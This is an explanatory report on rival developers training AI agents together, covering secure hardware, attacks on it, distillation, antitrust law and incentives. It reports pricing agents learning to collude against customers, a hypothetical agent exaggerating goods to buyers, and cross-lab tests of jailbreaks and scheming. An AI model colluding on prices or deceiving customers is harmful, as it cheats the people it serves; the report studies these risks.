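Two developers could use this to train their agents on a machine that neither of them controls:

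1. They agree on a training program, inspect its code and record its fingerprint.
2. A neutral host, such as a cloud company, starts the program in a trusted execution environment.
3. Each developer checks the attestation, then sends its encrypted weights and the key to unlock them directly to the program.
4. The two agents work together inside the environment, and the program updates both.
5. The program returns each agent's new weights only to the company that owns it, then deletes everything else.

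Secure hardware keeps the simplicity of a single host without letting the host copy the models. The companies have to trust the chip makers instead of the host, and rely on their own review of the program. That review also has to cover the operating system and drivers inside the protected area, since a flaw in any of these could leak the weights.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared the same machine with protection on and off. With protection on, running models on B200 GPUs was 1–3% slower with well-configured software and 30–40% slower with standard software. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower in the usual number format and 24% slower in FP8, which is faster but less precise. In one case, a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95.

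The slowdown comes from communication. Protection adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor gives a GPU a new task. In one test, one step of text generation involved about 185 tasks, so protection added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software that bundles the tasks together removes most of this delay. Training has a further delay that software can't remove, because the GPUs have to encrypt the results they constantly exchange.

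Other studies found varying overheads on older GPUs. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4–8% lower throughput on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21% longer for a seven-billion-parameter model and 27–30% longer for a larger one. Batch size probably explains part of the difference, since *EnclaveX* (2026) found that overhead is high for small batches and short inputs and shrinks as they grow. Training runs can use large batches, which may reduce their overhead.

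Running models on a protected processor without a protected GPU would be far slower. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that models of three to four billion parameters ran 14 times slower on a processor protected by TDX than on an unprotected GPU. They ran 13 times slower on the same processor without protection, so almost all of the slowdown came from not using a GPU.

These overheads are tiny compared with those of encrypted computation, but the measurements don't cover a frontier training run. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, too little to hold even one two-terabyte model, so two frontier developers would need several machines. Nvidia's protected mode blocks the direct connection that GPUs in different machines normally use, so data has to take a much slower encrypted path through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. A planned hardware standard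 would let GPUs and network cards communicate directly inside the protected area, but the tested machines do not support it yet.

### Attacks by someone with the machine

The neutral host can't read the weights through software, but it has physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses such access and equipment costing under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). They extracted secret keys, including some that sign attestations, from fully updated machines with Intel's and AMD's protection. An operator with those keys could run AI work unprotected on Nvidia GPUs while the attestation still appeared valid.

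Two similar attacks published shortly before TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail with advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Neither company promises that its products will stop attacks that require physical access.

For a joint run, forged attestations may be more serious than direct theft of keys from memory. A dishonest host could take its time extracting a signing key from one machine, then use it to convince both developers that a second, unprotected machine is secure and receive their weights there. The developers could accept attestations only from particular machines that they had inspected and locked away, with guards from both companies. They would then rely on guards and locks as well as cryptography, and neither rival could reasonably act as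 host, but their weights would still be much better protected than with an ordinary host.

### What each method hides

| Method | What it hides, and from whom | What someone still learns | What the companies must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each company's update, from the server and, with three or more independent companies, from the others | The total | Other companies not to collude |
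| Multi-party computation | Weights and messages that the companies secret-share, from every computing party | Any result the companies agree to reveal | The computing parties not to pool their shares and, in most fast systems, to follow the protocol |
| Homomorphic encryption | The data, from the server; the server's weights, from the data's owner | The output, to whoever holds the key | The encryption, and the server to do the right calculation |
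| Trusted execution environment | Weights and messages, from the host and the other company | Anything the approved program returns | The chip makers, the program and the host's physical security |

These methods protect weights and messages during computation but don't limit what a company does with the results. Jayashankar and colleagues explicitly exclude model stealing from the threats they consider, because the customer receives the model's output. If a neutral host returned full transcripts to both developers, each would receive the same 2.56 billion tokens of its rival's text as in a run with separate updates, and could distil the rival's model from them.

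The host could instead return to each company only its own updated weights. This would hide the transcripts from both developers, but it wouldn't completely prevent distillation. Suppose B's agent explains how it solved a problem and A's agent repeats the explanation in its reply. B's reasoning is now part of A's text, so if the attempt succeeds, the program trains A's agent to reproduce it. A could encourage this by instructing its agent to summarise everything its partner says. The training program would need to detect such copying, or the companies would have to agree on the instructions each gives its agent.

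Returning only scores would reveal much less. A pass-or-fail score for each of the 512,000 rollouts takes up 64 kilobytes in total, while 2.56 billion tokens of text take up roughly 10 gigabytes. But a company can't calculate an ordinary training update from scores alone, because it also needs the messages its agent was responding to. It could submit several versions of its agent and keep the one that scores best with the partner, but this is a slow way to improve a large model. Scores are better suited to testing agents before release than to training them.

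Both arrangements make problems hard to diagnose. If the seller's agent learned to give steep discounts, its developer couldn't read the negotiations to find out why. Engineers would also lose some of their tools, because Nvidia disables detailed GPU monitoring in protected mode to prevent it from leaking data. Ma, Li and Schmid similarly warn that private inference in general makes abuse harder to detect, because it hides prompts from the service.

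A developer would have good reason to hesitate before releasing an agent if nobody had read its training conversations. The companies could rehearse with open-weight models in ordinary conditions, which would expose faults in the program but not habits that appear only with their own agents. The host could also release a random sample of transcripts to both companies. A sample of one in every thousand would give each company 512 rollouts to read, with about 2.56 million tokens of its rival's text, which is little to distil from. But a harmful habit that appeared in one rollout in a thousand would have only about a 40% chance of appearing in the sample.

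## Competition law on joint research and training

Rivals that train agents together need an agreement, however well their hardware protects the weights. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) regulates such agreements because competitors can use them to stop competing. Joint research is common and usually lawful. The legal risk in a joint run comes mainly from what else the companies tell each other, whom they exclude, and what their agents learn.

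### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that delays a model on its own initiative does not break it. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

Courts use two main tests to decide what is unreasonable, as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal in themselves ("per se"), and the companies cannot defend them by pointing to good results. Most others come under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A case under the rule of reason usually has three steps:

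1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for instance by making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

A court might not count safety as a benefit when it judges an agreement between competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because it contradicted the Sherman Act's basic assumption that competition serves the public. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more receptive to a safety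 defence when the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. Even so, two developers would have a stronger defence if they argued that joint training makes their products work better together than if they argued that it makes the world safer.

Developers that lose an antitrust case can owe treble damages (three times the loss) to anyone their agreement harmed. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal agencies see no problem.

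### A worked example

Suppose companies A and B are the two leading developers of negotiating agents, with 40% and 30% of the market. Their agents act for both buyers and sellers, and many sales fail because A's agents misread B's. The companies sign a contract to train their agents together. Each company updates only its own agents, so neither has to share its weights.

A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to the training itself, because the companies are making something that neither could make alone. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), when it declined to treat a college football television plan as illegal per se because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on some rules. It still struck the plan down under the rule of reason, because the plan limited broadcasts and raised their price.

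A and B's combined share of 70% would help a plaintiff at the first step, but the plaintiff would still have to show harm. At the third step, the plaintiff could argue that each company should have trained alone against a varied pool of partners, or published a guide to how its agents set opening prices. The companies would then have to prove how much joint training adds. Their contract would be easier to defend if it left both free to improve their agents separately and to train with others.

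Sharing release plans is legally riskier. The companies need a common training schedule, so each has to know roughly when the other's next model will be ready. If A learns that B's new agent is six months away, A can delay its own. Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. But if A and B agreed to release nothing until the joint run ended, a plaintiff would call that an agreement to restrict output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal per se. A neutral operator could lower the risk by telling each company only which weeks to reserve its processors.

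Suppose A and B refuse to let C, a smaller developer, join. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court limited per se treatment of such exclusions mainly to groups that have market power or control something rivals need to compete. If customers came to prefer agents that know the A–B convention, C could argue that it needs access to the convention to compete. To reduce this risk, A and B could publish the convention or admit any developer that meets published technical and security standards. They could probably refuse a company with weak security if they applied the same standard to everyone.

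### Agents that learn to keep prices high

A and B also have customers who compete with each other. Suppose two camera shops each pay $60 for a camera that buyers value at $100. One shop uses A's agent and the other uses B's. If both agents quote $100, the shops split the sales and each earns an average of $20 per buyer. If one agent quotes $99, its shop wins the sale and earns $39. The other agent then quotes $98, and competition pushes the price towards $60.

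This changes if the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose each agent answers any undercutting by selling at cost from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value an agent places on profit from the next sale relative to the current one. Asking for $100 every time is worth 20 + 20δ + 20δ² + …, which equals 20 / (1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 39 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high therefore pays when

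20 / (1 − δ) > 39

which is true when δ is above about 0.49. An agent trained on single sales has no chance to learn this, but one trained on long series of sales against the same rival does.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning programs discover such strategies without any instruction to collude. The programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, observed each other's past prices, and learned from their own profits. The researchers measured the result as

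Δ = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means the profit of a perfect cartel. Two programs averaged 0.85, three averaged 0.64 and four averaged 0.56. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

These programs learned together. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn instead paired pricing programs with rivals they had not trained with. Collusion consistently broke down and prices became competitive, because each program had fitted its strategy too closely to its training partner. The same failure occurred in the driving game, but here it benefits customers. Joint training would remove this protection for customers along with the unwanted failures. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore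 advise regulators to watch for companies that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

Language models may need less practice than other pricing algorithms to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave pricing agents based on GPT-4 ordinary business instructions and had them compete in simulated markets. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions, such as how strongly they stressed long-term profit, substantially affected prices, and the agents' written plans aimed to avoid price wars.

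Simulated markets are simpler than real ones, and Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion* (2022), examined how the same kind of program works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. But Assad, Clark and colleagues found some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. In places with two stations, margins rose only when both seemed to have adopted pricing software, which is what one would expect if the software had weakened competition between them.

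Section 1 of the Sherman Act is hard to apply to agents that learn to collude by themselves, because it requires an agreement, and companies can lawfully observe and match each other's prices. Joint training would give a plaintiff a signed contract as evidence. Because that contract would cover training rather than prices, the plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement on prices. But if the developers saw in testing that their agents kept prices high, and released the agents anyway, a court could reasonably infer that the developers had agreed to the result.

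The reward can also create the problem directly. If two competing sellers share one reward, as agents do in MAGRPO, and that reward depends on their combined profit, they have the same goal as a cartel, and training would push both towards $100. A and B could avoid this by never putting two sellers in one rollout, or by rewarding sellers separately for single sales to new buyers. They should then test the finished agents against each other before release, since agents can carry habits from one setting into another.

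Customers' data needs similar care. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage for using private data from competing landlords in software that recommends rents to them. A settlement the department proposed in 2025 would bar RealPage from training its models on private data less than a year old. A and B would be safer training on invented prices than on their customers' current prices.

### Protection for research ventures

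The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection to a joint training run. Congress passed the original version in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. It extended the law to joint production in 1993.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint ventures for activities such as theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing, and the exchange of research information. A joint training run fits this description well. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who brings a frivolous claim may have to pay the companies' legal fees.

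The Act also reduces damages for ventures that notify the government. To qualify, the companies must tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who is taking part and what the project is for within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The agencies then publish a notice, but this does not mean they approve the venture, and either can still sue. If customers later prove that the venture cost them $50 million, the companies owe $50 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages of $150 million. The lower figure applies only to conduct within the scope of the notice, so a vague or incomplete description could leave the companies exposed to triple damages.

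The Act doesn't protect agreements among a venture's members to divide up markets or restrict the sale of their products, or exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that isn't reasonably required for the research. It generally doesn't protect restrictions on members' separate research either. It would therefore protect A and B's training runs but not an agreement on release dates. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow output restrictions that respond to a specific safety problem, under a transparent process with a time limit.

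Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes the notification process as generally unavailable for AI security work, because researchers often need to share a discovery quickly and without a formal contract. That objection is fair for an engineer who has just found a vulnerability, but it hardly applies to a joint training run, which takes months to prepare and needs a contract anyway.

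### The withdrawn guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a project. One covered collaborations whose members together had at most 20% of each affected market. Another, for competition in research, applied when at least three other independent groups had the means and incentive to do similar work.

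A and B are far too large for the 20% zone. They might have qualified for the research zone if three other developers were building comparable agents, but that zone would not have covered the prices those agents charged.

The agencies said they withdrew the guidelines because the text relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the FTC and now its chair, voted against withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to address cooperation on AI safety. Just Security lists RAND, the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott and the Competitive Enterprise Institute among those seeking guidance on AI security.

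Just Security published its analysis after a bill on AI security was introduced in Congress in July 2026. At that point the Justice Department and the FTC had issued no guidance on the subject, and no replacement for the 2000 guidelines is publicly known to have appeared since. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department gives its view of a specific proposal, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, which is too slow for a security emergency, but two developers planning a long training run could probably wait.

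### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), would exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, together with sponsors from both parties in the House. The bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about hacking threats.

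Section 2 of the bill lists six covered risks:

- a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health;
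- AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, operator, user or government overseer to monitor, control or shut it down;
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or serves a covered nation.

The first of Section 3's two exemptions lets companies exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so it could cover much of what a joint training run needs. The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, which means that only an insubstantial part of what they do can serve another purpose.

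The second exemption lets companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce a covered risk. Before they begin, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that explains the risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill doesn't require them to wait for an answer, and the department must keep the notice from the public.

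A company that receives information or assistance must use it for the security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The first exemption does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or the exchange of price or cost information.

Companies would have to claim the exemption as an affirmative defence. Once a plaintiff had brought an ordinary antitrust case, the companies would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that they acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. The exemption would therefore help a company win a lawsuit, but the company might still have to pay to defend itself.

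Under Section 4, the Attorney General can seek an injunction (a court order to stop) against conduct that is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies prove their defence.

### Whether joint training would fit

The bill would treat two kinds of joint run very differently.

| Requirement | Agents trained to complete more sales | Agents trained to report partners that evade monitoring |
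|---|---|---|
| Covered risk | None applies | Loss of control over AI |
| Exclusive purpose | No, the purpose is commercial | Yes, if other benefits are insubstantial |
| Limits on use | Broken when the agents go on sale | Uncertain if the agents go on sale |
| Ban on exchanging prices or costs | A problem if tasks use real data | Easy to meet |
| Prior notice | Needed only for an agreed delay, which would need a covered risk | Needed only for an agreed delay |

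The limits on use are hard to follow even in the second run. A company can restrict and log access to a document, but it cannot separate what its agent learned about reporting bad behaviour from everything else in the weights. If A's agent also became better at working with B's agent, A would be selling a better product partly because of B's help. A plaintiff could argue that improving the product was another substantial purpose. A and B could avoid this argument by training test agents that they never sell and using the findings to improve security in their products. However, that would be closer to shared research than to joint training, which is meant to create compatible products.

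S. 5105 would therefore do little for ordinary joint training, though it could help developers discuss distillation with each other or agree on a delay. It had not become law when consumers sued four AI companies in September. Gold (2026) reported that month, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, but the consumers' complaint states that Congress had enacted no such exemption. If S. 5105 does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

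### The September 2026 lawsuit

Four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* in federal court in Northern California on 18 September 2026. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google broke section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. They seek treble damages and an injunction on behalf of a nationwide class of subscribers.

The alleged agreement is unusual in being public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination across the industry in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026), the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and same-day posts by Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as acceptance. They also point to earlier safety talks between some of the companies. Stan notes in *The AI slowdown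 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

Subscribers' prices did not rise, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If the slowdown makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less than it would have been under competition, each subscriber has in effect overpaid by $2. The plaintiffs concede that the slowdown has not yet affected any product, because the alleged agreement was only days old and models take months to develop, but they argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives. A court may find this argument too speculative to support damages. It will also have to decide whether "I agree" on social media amounts to a binding plan or just an opinion.

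The companies had not responded to the complaint by 3 October, according to Levine. Their responses were due in mid-October. The court had not certified a class, and it scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Their theory would not closely fit a joint training run either, since the purpose of such a run is to improve products. It would fit much better if the run made either company hold back a release.

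The complaint should worry any developer that wants to ask for permission. Amodei's essay said that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one. Stan explains that the plaintiffs cite the request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. A and B would be wise to get advice privately and settle the legal questions before announcing a joint run.

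### Exemption, guidance or neither

Officials have mostly been unreceptive to an exemption for a slowdown. The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase implies that the leading companies want protection from challengers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. But the administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it does not oppose every form of cooperation.

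Supporters of an exemption argue that uncertainty about the law stops useful work that the law would allow. Company lawyers risk much more than they gain by approving a conversation with a rival. Chris Meserole, who runs the industry's Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. An analysis in Just Security points out that guidance from federal agencies cannot bind private plaintiffs or states. In cybersecurity, the agencies issued a reassuring statement in 2014, and Congress still found it necessary to pass a law 20 months later. The analysis is not neutral, since it comes from people who had drafted a similar proposal and whose institute advised the bill's sponsors, but it is right about the limits of guidance.

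The case for guidance alone is that much of this cooperation is probably lawful already. Guidance could explain which information researchers may share and how the agencies would judge a joint run, without giving anyone immunity. The agencies could also revise it as the technology changes. Felstead favours legislation in principle but sees guidance as the more immediate option. Felstead also warns against giving AI companies a general exemption from antitrust scrutiny.

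Opponents of both would leave safety to each company and to elected governments. The plaintiffs in *Buist* argue that companies should compete to be responsible and should not be able to excuse one another from making progress. A government that wanted a slowdown could order one. Felstead notes that obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy, so mandatory limits would largely remove the antitrust problem. Opponents can also argue that competition law is blamed for reluctance that has other causes. Just Security itself accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

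For ordinary joint training, guidance looks like a better remedy than a statutory exemption. The rule of reason already suits such training, the 1984 Act reduces the damages, and an exemption broad enough to cover commercial agents would also protect the two camera shops. The argument for a statute is stronger when companies need to share information about a threat within hours, because existing law is slow, or when they need to agree to hold back a dangerous model, because existing law disfavors such agreements.

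### European Union rules

A US exemption would not protect companies from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Agreements that break it are void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

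Article 101 also exempts agreements that improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, if they meet three further conditions. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction must be indispensable, and the companies must still face real competition. Joint training could qualify as technical progress, but A and B would have to show that they could not get the same benefit by training separately, as under the US rule of reason.

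Some research agreements qualify automatically under a "block exemption" regulation, which the Commission renewed in 2023. Competitors can use it if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25% when they sign. Two developers with 14% and 8% would meet this limit, but A and B, with a combined 70%, would not. The exemption covers the research period and, if the companies exploit the results jointly, seven years from the first sale. An agreement loses the exemption entirely if it fixes prices, limits output or stops the companies from doing independent research in unrelated fields.

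Even small developers might struggle to meet another condition, that the agreement must give every party full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. If the results of a joint run include both agents' new weights, the companies would have to share the weights that separate updates are designed to protect. They could define the results more narrowly, as the conventions the agents learned and the engineers' findings, but a regulator might not accept that definition when most of the value is in the weights.

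Companies that exceed the limit or cannot meet the access condition may still be acting lawfully. They must judge for themselves whether their agreement satisfies the general exception, and they bear the burden of proving that it does if the Commission or a rival challenges them.

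## Commercial incentives and what rivals already do together

Even a lawful joint run has to be worth the trouble to both companies, since either can refuse. Rival developers already test each other's models, share message formats and let the same outsiders inspect their systems. These projects mostly avoid the drawbacks of joint training.

### The decision as a game

Suppose companies A and B are each deciding whether to join a joint training run. Having compatible agents would add $50 million a year to each company's profit, and the cost of the run would reduce it by $10 million. Each company would also reveal some of its agent's abilities, which its rival would use to win customers. Stronger competition would also lower prices, so if a company lost $30 million this way, its rival would gain only $20 million and customers would save the other $10 million.

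| | Two equal developers, each | Leader A | Follower B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible agents | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| Cost of the run | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Own abilities revealed | −30 | −60 | −6 |
| Rival's abilities learned | +20 | +4 | +40 |
| Total | +30 | −16 | +74 |

Two equal developers both join. When A is far ahead, only B wants the run, and it doesn't happen.

B could pay A to take part, and any sum between 16 and 74 would leave both better off. Agreeing on a price is difficult because nobody knows in advance how much B will learn, and A can't show what it would reveal without revealing it.

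Sharing less text could work better than a payment. If the companies cut the shared text to a tenth, and the abilities revealed shrank in proportion, A would make about 34 and B about 43. That assumption is probably optimistic, because a short message can contain the most valuable part of a solution.

A's loss of 60 is realistic only for an unreleased model, since B can already buy text generated by A's released models. But A would most want to train a model with partners before releasing it to customers.

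A third developer, C, might prefer to let the others do the work. C waits until A and B release their agents, then trains alone against them. If this recovers 80% of the gain from compatibility and costs 2, C makes 38, compared with 30 for an equal developer that joins. Waiting pays whenever C can recover a fraction f of the gain such that

50f − 2 > 30

which means f above 0.64. A run is still worth 30 to each of the other two, so someone should eventually start one, but each of the three would rather be the one that waits.

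### Keeping customers inside one company's agents

The table gives A and B the same benefit from compatibility, which overstates the case for it when one company has most of the customers. Suppose A has 60% of the market, B and C have 20% each, and agents meet in proportion to these shares. Deals succeed 90% of the time between agents from the same company and 80% of the time between agents from different companies. Joint training raises the second figure to 90%.

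| Who trains together | Success for A's customers | For B's | For C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 86% | 82% | 82% |
| A and B | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| All three | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A's customers get better service from a joint run, but A loses its four-point lead. Without the run, a shop has a reason to pick A's agent simply because most buyers use it, and each shop that picks it gives the next one more reason to do the same. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro found the same pattern in a 1985 model of products that become more useful as more people use them. Companies with large networks tended to oppose compatibility, even when it would have benefited society, and companies with small networks tended to want it.

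This incentive is weaker if the market is evenly divided, or if failed deals discourage people from using agents at all. It also depends on agents from the same company cooperating better with each other than with rivals' agents, which no developer has shown for commercial agents at this scale.

C does worst when A and B train without it, falling from level with B to six points behind. Whether other companies' joint runs help or hurt a small developer depends largely on how easily it can learn the resulting convention from outside. If the convention is visible in ordinary use, C can practise against the released agents, provided their terms of service allow it. Otherwise, C needs an invitation to join the runs. Even if invited, it would need to do much the same engineering work as A, for the benefit of fewer customers.

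### The Bach or Stravinsky model

Torges analyses the developers' choice with a standard game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends would both rather go to a concert together than go alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In the same way, A might want all agents to treat an opening price as final, while B wants them to haggle. With some illustrative payoffs, A's first:

| | B's agent uses firm prices | B's agent haggles |
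|---|---|---|
| A's agent uses firm prices | 40, 20 | 0, 0 |
| A's agent haggles | 0, 0 | 20, 40 |

If A commits first, B does best to follow, because it gets 20 by matching A and nothing otherwise. If both choose at once, the outcome is uncertain. In the only equilibrium where both choose at random, each company picks its favourite with probability 2/3. They fail to match 5/9 of the time and average about 13 each, less than the 20 either would get by accepting the other's favourite.

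Repeating the game doesn't solve the problem, because both companies may hold out. A company that holds out for one release loses 20, but if its rival then gives way, the first company gains an extra 20 on every later release.

Torges concludes that coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead. The follower could then adapt to the leader's released agent, and no joint run would be necessary. A joint run would be more useful in a close race, because developers settle their designs before they know what the others have chosen. Close rivals also have the most balanced incentives in the first table.

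The model assumes two developers who know about the problem, can solve it technically and face negligible costs. It also assumes that both lose when their agents don't match. I trust this last assumption least for a dominant company.

If mismatched agents are worth 25 to A because they keep customers from leaving, A will accept a convention of firm prices but never one of haggling. If they are worth more than 40, A will not want any common convention.

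With a third developer, any one of them can leave the work to the others, which Torges rules out for a game of this kind. Torges also expects agreements on compatible features to need little enforcement, because a company that breaks a shared convention hurts itself. That is true of the convention, but a partner in a joint training run can follow it and still distil its rival's text.

Torges is more hopeful about developers' ignorance, because companies that don't know which arrangement will favour them have less to argue about and care mainly about reaching some agreement. This may hold for distant, high-stakes conflicts between AI systems. But for retail prices, A and B could run simulated sales to find out which convention favours them, so they would do better to agree on how to choose one before they run any.

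### Ownership and blame

If each company updates its own model, it keeps its own weights, but nobody clearly owns the convention the agents develop. US appeals courts have held that a patent needs a human inventor (2022) and that copyright needs a human author (2025). A convention that two agents worked out by themselves would probably get neither protection. The companies could agree to keep it secret, but customers would see it when they used the released agents.

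Ending the partnership is also awkward, because B's agent keeps what it learned from the run even if a contract requires B to delete A's transcripts. B could go back to weights it saved before the run, but it would lose all the training it has done since.

Suppose A's agent learned during the run that B's agents buy more cameras when it exaggerates the cameras' condition, and a customer later sues A. A could argue that B's agents taught its agent to exaggerate, and B could reply that A tested the agent and chose to release it. B has the better argument, but a court would want the training transcripts, and neither company would have them if a neutral hardware host had deleted them.

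The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any of them. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as a bad deal an agent makes on a camera. No court has decided whether a training partner would be liable for a rival's agent. Two developers could agree before training together that whoever releases an agent pays for the harm it does, unless the partner broke the rules of the joint training run.

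### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to a joint technical project in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. To keep safeguards outside the models from interfering with the tests, both companies relaxed some of them.

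The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both matched o3's perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret. They were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions that invite made-up answers, they refused up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models answered more often and made more mistakes. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming. In the other half of the exchange, VentureBeat reports, GPT-4.1 and similar chat models were easier to misuse than reasoning models.

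OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. In one test, for example, people had found the trick prompts by attacking particular models. OpenAI then tried the same prompts on the others, which may have had different weaknesses.

The safety evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models fit the incentive game well. Both companies exposed models that anyone could already use, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time it published its results. Neither company's training depended on the other, so neither had to keep to a schedule or worry about a corrupted reward. The companies also didn't need to trust each other in general. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Anthropic's tools the same month, over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

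The companies could again agree to relax safeguards for a joint run, since automatic filters would interfere with training too. They could also start with this kind of mutual testing to find out how badly their agents work together before either commits to more.

### Talks and shared warnings

By September 2026, OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited airlines as a precedent for rivals cooperating on safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment, and Lehane did not mention joint training.

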